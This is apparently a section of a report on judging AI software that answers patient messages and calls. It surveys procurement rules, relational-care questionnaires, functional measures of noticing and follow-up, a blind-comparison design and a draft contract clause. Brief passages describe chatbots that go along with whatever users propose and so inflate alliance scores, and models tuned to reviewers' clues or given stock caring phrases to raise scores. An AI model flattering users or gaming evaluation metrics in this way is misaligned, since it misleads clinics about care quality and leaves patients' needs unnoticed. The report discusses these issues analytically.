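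The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to fund, published its *Evidence Standards Framework* for digital products in 2018 and extended it to AI in 2022. The framework requires the strongest evidence for products that diagnose, treat or guide clinical decisions, and less for products meant only to save money or release staff time. The lower requirement is reasonable for software that orders stationery, but a product that takes over phone calls may save time because it drops part of what happened in them. Its supplier could still describe it as a time-saver, and so need less evidence.

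In its April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England tells organisations to complete a safety case and a data protection assessment, check whether the product counts as a medical device, and monitor it after launch. Clinicians remain responsible for reviewing the notes.

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required vendors of certified electronic health records to disclose 31 items of information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, known risks, and measures of its validity and fairness. The rule covers software that supports decisions, so a tool that only writes notes may fall outside it. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping these disclosures, so a hospital buying now should check what its vendor must still disclose.

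The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued voluntary joint guidance in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, bias and staff training.

| Document | Safety and accuracy | Cost and time | Experience | Where relational outcomes could fit |
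|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS assessment criteria (2021) | Safety case, hazard log | Not scored | Usability, accessibility | Hazard log |
| NICE framework (2022) | Evidence of effectiveness for higher-risk products | Budget impact; cost-effectiveness if the financial risk is high | Acceptability to users | Description of care before and after |
| NHS scribe guidance (2025) | Safety case, device status, monitoring | No set threshold | No set threshold | Local monitoring |
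| US disclosure rule (2025) | Validity, fairness, known risks | Not required | Not required | Studies of "other outcomes" |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (2025) | Monitoring, event reporting, bias checks | No set threshold | Telling patients about AI use | Local monitoring |

None of these documents requires a supplier to show that patients still feel listened to or that somebody follows up, but most allow a buyer to ask about both. A hospital could treat "patient mentions a new symptom while asking for something else" as a hazard, and the supplier would then have to explain how the software deals with it. The NICE framework calls for a description of the care pathway with and without the product. If the description of current care includes the nurse's phone call, the buyer can see before signing a contract that the new pathway lacks it. The US rule calls for references to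 studies of how a tool affected deaths, illness, length of stay "or other outcomes", which could include trust or missed follow-up.

In each case, somebody at the hospital has to know about the work and write it down. A purchasing team that has only seen the message log won't think to write down the phone call.

### The case for narrow criteria

Officials and benchmark designers have good reasons to keep their criteria narrow. An inspector can check whether a hazard log exists. A hospital can end a contract because a supplier lost its security certificate, but would struggle to end one because the software's rapport was no longer authentic. A losing bidder could challenge a score for warmth much more easily than a score for accuracy.

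Even simple judgements are hard to make consistently. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians marked the same answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and their agreement averaged only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the three-model jury and clinicians was slightly higher, at 0.47, though both estimates are imprecise. Scores for trust or reassurance would probably vary more, and a small difference between two products would then mean little.

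Good criteria are also expensive. Zheng and colleagues' physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria, plus 2 to 4 hours on review, and the whole set cost about 1.6 million yuan. If a regulator required every supplier to pay for a similar set, only the largest companies might remain in the market.

Narrow criteria also protect patients, because a charming model that gives wrong answers can do more harm than a curt but accurate one. Accuracy should come first, and the best model in the InclusionMed index scored only 49 out of 100 on tasks that mostly tested medical accuracy.

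These are strong arguments for requiring safety and accuracy, but weaker ones for measuring nothing else. Some relational work is as easy to check as a security certificate. A buyer can ask whether a patient who reports a new symptom gets a call, who makes it and how soon, and can put the answers in the contract. In the purchasing example, the clinic chose wrongly because it gave the nurse's unmeasured work a value of zero, and even a rough estimate could have corrected that. Feelings such as trust are harder to write into a contract, so a national rule may never set a pass mark for them. A hospital can still ask patients about them before it renews a contract.

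## How relational work could be specified and measured

Before a clinic can put relational work into a contract, it has to decide what the work is for. In the refill example, the purpose of the nurse's phone call was to find out why the patient was sleeping in a chair and to get her help if she needed it. A measure of the nurse's work should therefore show whether the nurse found the need, asked about it and arranged for someone to deal with it. Most existing questionnaires about relationships in health care record how people felt. That matters too, but a patient can feel well looked after even if nobody has noticed what she needs.

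### Ratings by patients

Patients fill in the CARE Measure (short for Consultation and Relational Empathy) straight after an appointment. They rate the practitioner from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on ten items, for a total between 10 and 50:

- making you feel at ease
- letting you tell your story
- really listening
- being interested in you as a whole person
- fully understanding your concerns
- showing care and compassion
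- being positive
- explaining things clearly
- helping you to take control
- making a plan of action with you.

Its designers define relational empathy as understanding the patient's situation, communicating that understanding and checking that it is right, and acting on it helpfully. This is close to what the nurse did. But the items measure it only through the patient's impression, so a patient who doesn't know that sleeping upright can be a warning sign won't give anyone a lower score for missing it.

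*Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) tested the measure with 17 nurses and 774 patients in Scotland. 73% of patients called the items very important to that day's appointment. However, 48% gave the maximum score of 50, and when nearly all scores are close to the maximum, it is hard to tell one nurse from another. With 60 questionnaires per nurse, the reliability of the nurses' average scores was 0.6, where 1 would mean that the differences between them were entirely real. The usual standard for high-stakes decisions is 0.8, which on these figures would take about 160 questionnaires per nurse. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, a Japanese study of nine doctors, needed only 38 per doctor, so the number varies a lot between settings.

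Scores on the ten items were also very closely correlated (an internal consistency of 0.97). Bikker and colleagues see this as a strength because it suggests that the items measure one thing. It also means that a manager can't use the listening item to assess listening separately.

National surveys have a similar problem. Patients in the English GP Patient Survey rate their doctor on seven points, including giving them enough time, asking about symptoms, listening and taking problems seriously. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, compared patients' answers to these questions with the judgement of four doctors who taught communication skills and had watched films of the same 56 consultations. The correlation was only 0.29. When the doctors thought the communication was good, patients usually agreed. But patients gave at least 75 out of 100 to eight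 of the 19 consultations that the doctors rated worst.

The patients may have been right, because they knew things the film didn't show, such as how the doctor had treated them before. But some of them had reservations that they left off the form. In *Investigating the meaning of 'good' or 'very good' patient evaluations of care* (Burt, Newbould and colleagues, 2017), 50 patients watched the film of their own consultation and talked it through. Where they had ticked "very good", 84.6% of their comments on that point were positive, compared with only 41.9% where they had ticked "good". One patient who had ticked "good" or "very good" said that the doctor "wasn't very caring and she wasn't concerned about it at all".

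Both studies conclude that scores are more useful for comparing services than as absolute grades. A clinic could therefore learn something by comparing its ratings before and after introducing a chatbot, but very little from a supplier's claim that 94% of users rated the chatbot good or very good. The same share of English patients already give their GP those ratings on every question about communication.

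Software can also change what patients think of their doctors. *Does an app make patients happy?* describes a German trial in which an app took the medical history before an urgent care consultation. Patients in the app group rated the doctor better on 12 of 17 items, although the difference for listening was not significant. The ratings therefore reflect the whole service rather than the doctor or the app alone.

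### The working alliance with a chatbot

Therapists use working alliance scales to measure how well they and their clients work together. The scales cover agreement on goals, agreement on tasks and the bond between therapist and client. According to *A bridge, not a destination*, the alliance is among the strongest predictors of how therapy turns out. Researchers have adapted the scales to software with small changes in wording. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, for example, users rated the statement "The chatbot and I were working towards mutually agreed upon goals".

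Chatbots do well on these scales. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* reports strong bonds with a mental health chatbot called Clare within three to five days. It also cites an average bond score of 3.8 among 36,070 users of another chatbot, Woebot, where 3.45 or above counts as high. These scores are comparable to those for in-person therapy.

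The meaning of the scores is less clear. A chatbot that goes along with whatever the user proposes would get full marks for agreeing on goals, but agreement means more from a therapist, who could have refused. *A bridge, not a destination* warns that users may be projecting relational qualities onto the software. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found higher alliance scores among people who used chatbots more often, but the bond may be a cause or a result of frequent use. Therapists value the alliance because it predicts recovery. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence that a particular chatbot's scores predict recovery, because scores that predict only more use would measure retention.

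### Continuity, coordination and missed care

*Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care* distinguishes three meanings of continuity: seeing as few clinicians as possible, having care that the clinicians coordinate well, and feeling that there is a caring relationship. The usual statistic, the Bice–Boxerman index, covers only the number of clinicians and how the contacts are spread among them. It equals (Σnᵢ² − N) / (N × (N − 1)), where nᵢ is the number of contacts with clinician i and N is the total number of contacts. The result runs from 0, if the patient never sees anyone twice, to 1, if the patient always sees the same person.

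Suppose the woman with heart failure contacts her clinic six times in a year and deals with her usual nurse four times and with two other people once each:

Index = (4² + 1² + 1² − 6) ÷ (6 × 5) = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40

If a chatbot takes all six contacts and the clinic counts it as a clinician, the index rises to (36 − 6) ÷ 30 = 1, a score of perfect continuity, even if the chatbot retains nothing about her between conversations. A clinic should therefore calculate the index for human contacts only, and test separately whether the software can use what a patient said last time.

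The Relational Coordination Survey is a questionnaire that measures coordination between staff. Staff rate whether their communication with every other role is frequent, timely, accurate and aimed at solving problems, and whether the two roles share goals, share knowledge and respect each other. According to *Communication and Relational Ties in Inter-Professional Teams in Norwegian Specialized Health Care*, it is one of ten teamwork measures that met a review's criteria for validity. *Enhancing veteran care through relational facilitation* reports that it takes about ten minutes. In *Digitally-mediated coordination in healthcare*, researchers also used it among doctors who consult each other remotely.

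The questions about communication still apply when one of the "roles" is a triage chatbot. A GP can say whether its summaries arrive on time, are accurate and help to solve the problem. But it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot respects the GP. A clinic could instead ask staff about the colleagues they deal with through the software, because receptionists and doctors who stop talking to each other may understand each other's work less well over time.

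In missed-care surveys, nurses report what they left undone. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* reviews several. In five studies that used a 13-item list called RN4CAST, comforting or talking to patients was the task nurses most often left undone on their last shift, with figures from 46% in England to 82% in Germany. With another list, MISSCARE, the most common omission was helping patients to walk, so the ranking depends partly on the list. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Preliminary Psychometric Evaluation of the Romanian Version* cites a pooled estimate of 33% for missed emotional support, but the studies' results varied too much for any single figure to be meaningful.

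These surveys are still among the better ways to tell whether released time reaches patients. If a ward introduces scribes and its nurses still report having no time to comfort anyone, the time went elsewhere. But a nurse can report only the omissions she knows about, so she can't list a message that software closed without her seeing it. The patients' version, which *Patients' Perception of Missed Nursing Care in a Tertiary Hospital* describes, partly fills this gap because patients report whether they knew who their nurse was, whether anyone listened to them and whether anyone discussed their treatment with them.

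| Instrument | Who supplies the answers | Use when one party is software |
|---|---|---|
| CARE Measure | Patients | Works for ease and clear explanations; "interested in you as a whole person" becomes an impression only |
| Patient-experience survey | Patients | Works for the whole service, as a comparison over time |
| Working alliance scale | Patients | Works for goals and tasks if the software can disagree; the bond is one-sided |
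| Bice–Boxerman index | Appointment records | Works only for contacts with humans |
| Relational Coordination Survey | Staff | Works for communication; mutual respect does not apply |
| Missed-care survey | Nurses or patients | Works for staff whose workload changes; nurses can't report messages they never saw |

### From feelings to functions

A different approach is to record how the clinician or the software responded to a sign of trouble. The most developed version, Content Coding for Contextualization of Care (4C), comes from research on doctors' visits. A coder listens to a recording of the visit and notes any sign that the patient is struggling, any question about it, the circumstance behind it, and any plan that takes that circumstance into account.

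*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient whose diabetes had got worse. The doctor asked why and learned that thieves had twice taken the medicines from the entrance to the patient's home. The doctor had the medicines sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and four months later the patient's blood sugar had improved. A doctor who didn't ask might have increased the dose. As *Implementation of a patient-collected audio recording audit & feedback quality improvement program* points out, the medical record would then suggest that the doctor had done everything right.

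Weiner and colleagues applied this method to 4,496 visits that patients recorded at six medical centres for US veterans. Clinicians asked about 55% of 6,860 warning signs. More than half of those questions revealed a relevant circumstance, and patients volunteered another 821 circumstances. When the plan took the circumstance into account, the problem improved within four to six months in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when it didn't. Trained coders agree about 85% of the time on whether a plan takes the circumstance into account.

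The difference in outcomes is large, but the problems doctors are most likely to address may also be the easiest to solve. In a later randomised trial, *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), software showed clinicians information about patients' circumstances at the start of the visit. Those clinicians asked about 59% of warning signs, compared with 50% without the software, and more of their plans took account of the circumstances. Yet 42.6% of the problems improved in that group and 48.5% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. More questions are therefore a sign of better attention, but a clinic still has to check whether patients benefit.

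*Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (Shetty, Gregor and colleagues, 2026) adapts another coding scheme to portal messages. The researchers read 1,100 messages from a Pennsylvania health system and found that 52.4% contained an opening for empathy, usually because the patient described a problem. Only 13.2% of the clinicians' replies to these counted as highly empathic. Coders agreed well, so the scheme is reliable, but its ranking of replies can mislead a buyer. Wishing the patient well counts as high empathy, while asking whether a painful cyst looks less inflamed, to decide about antibiotics, falls in the category below, for replies that deal with the problem directly. A clinic that cares about noticing would want to give the question more credit.

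### Five measures for messages and calls

A clinic could adapt these methods into five measures that apply equally to a nurse, a model, or a nurse working with a model.

**Unstated needs found** is the share of messages in which whoever handled the message identified a need that the patient had not asked for help with. The total has to be a fixed set, such as all messages from adults in a given month. Wang and Wang recommend fixing such totals before launch, because otherwise a service can improve its figure by deciding afterwards which messages were eligible.

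**Questions before advice.** Reviewers identify the messages that lack a fact needed for safe advice, then count how often somebody obtained that fact before advising. They don't count all questions, because that would reward pointless ones.

**Messages passed to staff.** Software should pass some messages to a person. Reviewers need to count both the messages it should have passed on but didn't and those it passed on needlessly, because a model that passes on everything never misses a case but saves no time. They also need to record how long each message waited before somebody opened it.

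For every open problem, the record should show who is responsible for follow-up, when it is due, and whether it was done. The last part is essential because naming someone may not improve care. In April 2014, England gave every patient aged 75 or over a named GP. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne et al., 2019) reports that practices had notified 97% of these patients within two years, but the patients' continuity index fell from 0.434 to 0.403, much as it did among younger patients without a named GP. Emergency admissions didn't improve either. In Sweden, patients with a named GP did have better continuity, but *Enabling patient–physician continuity in Swedish primary care* found that the link disappeared after adjusting for differences between patients and between practices.

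A clinic should report how many hours the software released and how many of them went to patients already on the list, additional patients, checking the software, other work, or staff cuts. Logs can't supply all of this, but observers like those who timed consultations for Tan and colleagues in Singapore could follow a random sample of whole shifts. Wang and Wang also want hospitals to distinguish hours saved from money saved, because a hospital that frees ten minutes in each of six nurses' shifts can't cut an hour of anyone's pay.

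Topaz and Lipschuetz propose four indicators that overlap with these: nurses' time with patients, whether patients felt seen, heard and cared for, whether nurses thought they had enough time, and nurses' burnout. They would be useful alongside the five measures, especially on wards, where much of the work involves no message or call. They would not be enough on their own, because a nurse could have plenty of time, a contented patient and no burnout, and still miss the swollen ankles. Topaz and Lipschuetz themselves separate relational care from its results, and call existing satisfaction surveys "crude proxies for genuine connection".

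### The refill request, measured

Applied to the invented example, the five measures separate three ways of handling the message that would look the same in the log:

| Measure | The nurse who phoned | A colleague who only renewed | A model that renews and flags the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated need found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Question before advice | Yes, by phone | No | Left to the nurse who gets the flag |
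| Hand-back | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, with the minutes until somebody opens it |
| Named person and date | The nurse; date of the weight check | Nobody | Nobody until a nurse accepts it |
| Released time | None | Went to the next message | Unknown until the clinic records it |

The measures depend on which records reviewers read. The nurse renewed the tablets before she phoned, so a reviewer who stopped reading when the message closed would conclude that she had asked nothing. Shetty and colleagues checked the records of 30 patients whose messages had received no direct reply, and found that in seven cases the clinician had responded in another way within 48 hours, for example by phoning, refilling a prescription or booking an appointment. Reviewers should therefore see the calls, orders and bookings from the two days after each message.

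Real refill requests do contain such remarks. One patient in Shetty and colleagues' sample asked for another refill and added that "nobody ever called me to let me know what was going on". Another had stopped taking a blood thinner for two days and then got scared. But the human baseline for noticing may be low. One doctor in *Physicians’ Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* said a physician can authorise five medicines with one click, while another preferred to phone to correct misunderstandings. *Physician assessments of medication adherence and decisions to intensify medications* found that clinicians recognised only 37% of the patients whose pharmacy records had large gaps between refills.

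Software could check every patient for such gaps, so it might easily do this part of the work better than staff. Refill data show that a pharmacy dispensed the tablets but, as *Medication nonadherence* explains, not whether or how the patient took them, so the software would still need to ask.

Reviewers of text will also miss some visual signs. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, specialists described 25 cases in which they had taken account of a patient's circumstances. What the patient said had alerted them in 72% of cases, medical facts in 44%, and something they saw, such as the patient's physical ability or emotions, in 12%.

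### A blind comparison

A clinic could test whether automation reduces the number of unstated needs found by randomly assigning incoming messages to staff or to the software. Without random assignment, the software might look good because staff had kept the difficult messages.

Nurses would then review a random sample of messages from each group without knowing who handled them. A reviewer first reads only the patient's message and writes down any possible unstated need. She then sees a plain list of the questions, calls, bookings and hand-backs from the next two days. She shouldn't see the reply itself at this stage, because its style might give away who wrote it. A second nurse repeats some of the reviews to check how often the two nurses agree.

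Suppose staff find an unstated need in 5% of messages, and the clinic wants to be able to detect a fall to 3%. Both figures are invented, but a fall of this size would mean 200 more missed needs in every 10,000 messages. The number of messages needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.03. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

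n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,500

This assumes that every message is independent, which is unlikely because some clinicians notice more than others. Messages that one clinician handles therefore tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation measures how similar they are, and 0.02 is a plausible low value. With 50 messages per clinician, the sample has to grow by this factor:

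1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

That brings the total to about 3,000 messages per group, from 60 clinicians. Taking ten messages each from more clinicians would lower the factor to 1.18 and the total to about 1,770, so it is better to sample more clinicians and take fewer messages from each.

If the software replies without a human editor, its messages don't need to be grouped by clinician, so 1,500 messages may be enough for the software's side of the comparison. But the result then applies to only one version of one model, and the clinic would need a new sample after a major update.

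If reviewers overlook one in five of the needs that somebody found, they would record rates of 4% and 2.4%, and the basic sample would need to rise from 1,500 to about 1,900. Even with enough messages, the study has a one in five chance of missing a real fall of this size, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the software is as good as the staff.

A smaller study could concentrate on messages that contain a clue. If one in ten does, then finding needs in 5% of all messages means picking up half of the clues, and 3% means picking up 30%. By the same formula, each group would need only about 90 messages with clues, which reviewers could find by screening roughly 900. The definition of a clue would have to be strict, since about half of the messages in Shetty and colleagues' sample mentioned some difficulty. This design also can't count needs that the screeners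 overlook.

Actors could fill that gap. Researchers already train them to play patients and rate medical students' empathy, as in *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*. An actor who sends the same refill request to a nurse and a chatbot knows the hidden need behind it, but not how a frightened patient would have phrased the request.

### A draft contract clause

A clinic buying software to answer portal messages could start from the following clause. The numbers are placeholders, and a lawyer would have to adapt the clause to local law.

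A contract between a clinic and a software supplier could specify noticing and follow-up in the following terms. The supplier must ensure that the software passes any message containing a possible sign of an unmet need to staff within 15 minutes, whether or not the patient has asked for help with it. If the software lacks a fact it needs to give safe advice, it must ask the patient or pass the message to staff before giving advice. For each message passed on, the clinic must record the name of the person responsible, a follow-up date and the outcome, and must give that person time for this work and authority to overrule the software. Each quarter, the clinic must draw random samples of 300 messages handled by the software and 300 handled by staff, and have nurses who do not know which is which review them with the records of the following two days. The supplier must provide the necessary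 logs without charge. If the software fails to pass on a message and a patient suffers or narrowly avoids serious harm, the clinic may suspend the affected use at once, and good average results must not delay the suspension. Each quarter, the clinic must also publish the staff hours that the software released and how they were used. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its instructions, and the clinic may repeat the review before accepting the change. Neither party may use the review to set an individual staff member's pay.

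Some of these duties fall on the clinic because a supplier can't provide a nurse to make the phone call. Current purchasing rules let buyers add terms like these but don't require them. The paragraph on suspension follows Wang and Wang's principle that benefits can't offset a serious safety failure. The paragraph on notice would have helped the eating disorders charity that said it hadn't known its chatbot had acquired a generative feature.

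The quarterly sample is too small to detect a fall from 5% to 3%, since nurses would find about 15 needs in one group and nine in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. But if reviewers find no serious failures in 300 messages, the true rate of such failures is probably below 1%. Ten clinics that pooled one quarter's results would have 3,000 messages in each group, enough for the full comparison.

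### Goodhart's law and scripted caring

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The broader version of his law covers any measure that people aim for, including all five above. To score well, a developer could make a model end every reply with "Is anything else worrying you?", or a clinic could put one manager's name on every follow-up. This can happen without anybody cheating. Under the English named-GP scheme, practices had to tell patients who their GP was, and they did, but nobody had to make sure that patients saw that GP.

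The same problem arises with scripted caring. Pugh argued that scripts degrade a relationship. A score that rewards caring phrases would encourage managers to write more scripts. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* (Salehi, Schwartz and Weiner, 2026) describes reassurance that failed as care. The parents of a four-month-old were anxious about his belly button, and the father wondered about a hernia. The trainee doctor repeatedly told them it looked normal, but interrupted them and never explored what was worrying them. Shetty and colleagues' scheme lists reassurance as a mark of high empathy, so a coder might have given this doctor credit.

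Measures tied to function are harder to fake because a reviewer judges whether the question fits the clue. "Is anything else worrying you?" wouldn't count as asking about the chair. Developers can still train a model on the kinds of clue that reviewers look for, so the problem remains. But if the model then catches those clues in real patients, it is doing what the clinic wanted, provided that reviewers keep adding new clues.

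Keeping scores out of pay should also reduce the temptation, and some evidence suggests that feedback can work without money. In the veterans' study, clinicians saw anonymous examples from recorded visits at their regular meetings, and some earned education credits. They became more likely to ask about warning signs, and the share of known circumstances that they addressed rose from 67% to 72%, a small gain for a two-year programme. The team estimated that the programme, which cost $337,242, saved $25.2 million by avoiding hospital stays. The savings figure is much less certain than the cost because it rests on a modest fall in admissions, which other changes at the hospitals might partly explain, and emergency visits didn't fall.

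Topaz and Lipschuetz, by contrast, want payers to link reimbursement to relationship-centred measures, and hospitals to link financial incentives to quality and staff retention. The multitask model gives their view some support, because it predicts that unpaid work gets less effort when other work is rewarded. If a hospital earns more for each additional patient, a listening score with no payment attached may have little effect.

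The two positions are compatible if payment goes to the organisation and doesn't depend on individuals' scores. A payer could fund protected nursing time, or pay a clinic for carrying out the blind review whatever it finds, without paying anyone for each unstated need they identify. Leaving listening out of a nurse's bonus will help only if the bonus doesn't reward closing messages quickly either. The reliability figures for the CARE Measure are also a practical reason not to pay individuals by their ratings, since a nurse's bonus would depend heavily on which patients happened to fill in the form.

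### Paperwork and surveillance

Nurses already spend a large part of their shift on records, so making them tick "noticed something" after every message would leave them less time to notice things. Sampling avoids most of this because staff work as usual and a few reviewers later read a random selection of messages. At three minutes each, reviewing 6,000 messages for a comparison would take 300 hours of nurses' time, which is a lot for one clinic but modest for a region about to automate millions of messages. The veterans' programme cost about $75 per recorded visit, including the feedback. Reviewing messages should be cheaper because the text already exists.

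The worry about surveillance is harder to dismiss. Salehi and colleagues argue that only hidden recording reveals what clinicians do when nobody seems to be watching. In their study, parents carried concealed recorders into appointments with trainee doctors at a children's clinic. There were 50 warning signs, such as missed appointments and a daily medicine that had run out, and the trainees asked about only six. Parents rarely explained the other 44 unprompted, so those problems usually stayed hidden. Earlier studies by the same group found that doctors who asked good questions when observed often failed to do so with real patients.

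The results were useful, but only 17 of the 51 trainees agreed to take part, which suggests that many clinicians dislike the idea. Secrecy may also be less necessary than Salehi and colleagues suggest. In the veterans' study, most patients could choose whether to hide the recorder, and clinicians were no more likely to ask about warning signs when they could see the recorder. But all the clinicians knew that some patients were recording, so the comparison can't show how they behave when nobody is.

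A clinic could therefore tell staff that it samples messages, remove names before anyone discusses the results, and delete the samples afterwards. It should also ask patients for permission to record calls. These safeguards can fail because a manager who has the data may be tempted to look up a particular nurse. Having an outside body review the samples and give the clinic only totals and anonymous examples would prevent this.

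### Conditions for a relationship

Some critics of empathy scores hold that a relationship can't be measured at all, because it exists between two particular people and changes over time. There is some support for this view in the results from the instruments above. Patients tick "good" and then describe indifference, and a chatbot can earn a high score for a bond that only one side could feel. The five functional measures don't resolve the objection, because they cover only noticing and following up. They would record that the nurse discovered the husband's death, but not how she listened.

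A clinic can measure the conditions that a relationship needs without scoring conversations. It can record how often a patient deals with the same nurse, how long they have known each other, and how much unhurried time the nurse has. Topaz and Lipschuetz propose minimum contact times between nurses and patients, workload limits, and audits to check that managers respect both.

Good conditions don't guarantee a good relationship. Among the Scottish nurses, CARE scores rose only slightly with how well the patient knew the nurse (a correlation of 0.22) and with the length of the appointment (0.12). Scores clustered near the maximum, which probably hides part of the effect, but some nurses evidently make patients feel understood in a few minutes when others can't in half an hour. A minimum time can also become a target, with nurses staying at the bedside only to meet it.

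Measures of the conditions for relational work, such as continuity and contact time, are most informative when those conditions are poor. If a patient has dealt with six different people in six contacts, and none of them had more than four minutes, a buyer can tell without an empathy score that a lasting relationship was unlikely. A clinic considering automation could start by counting how many of its patients are already in this position, because they have the least continuity to lose.
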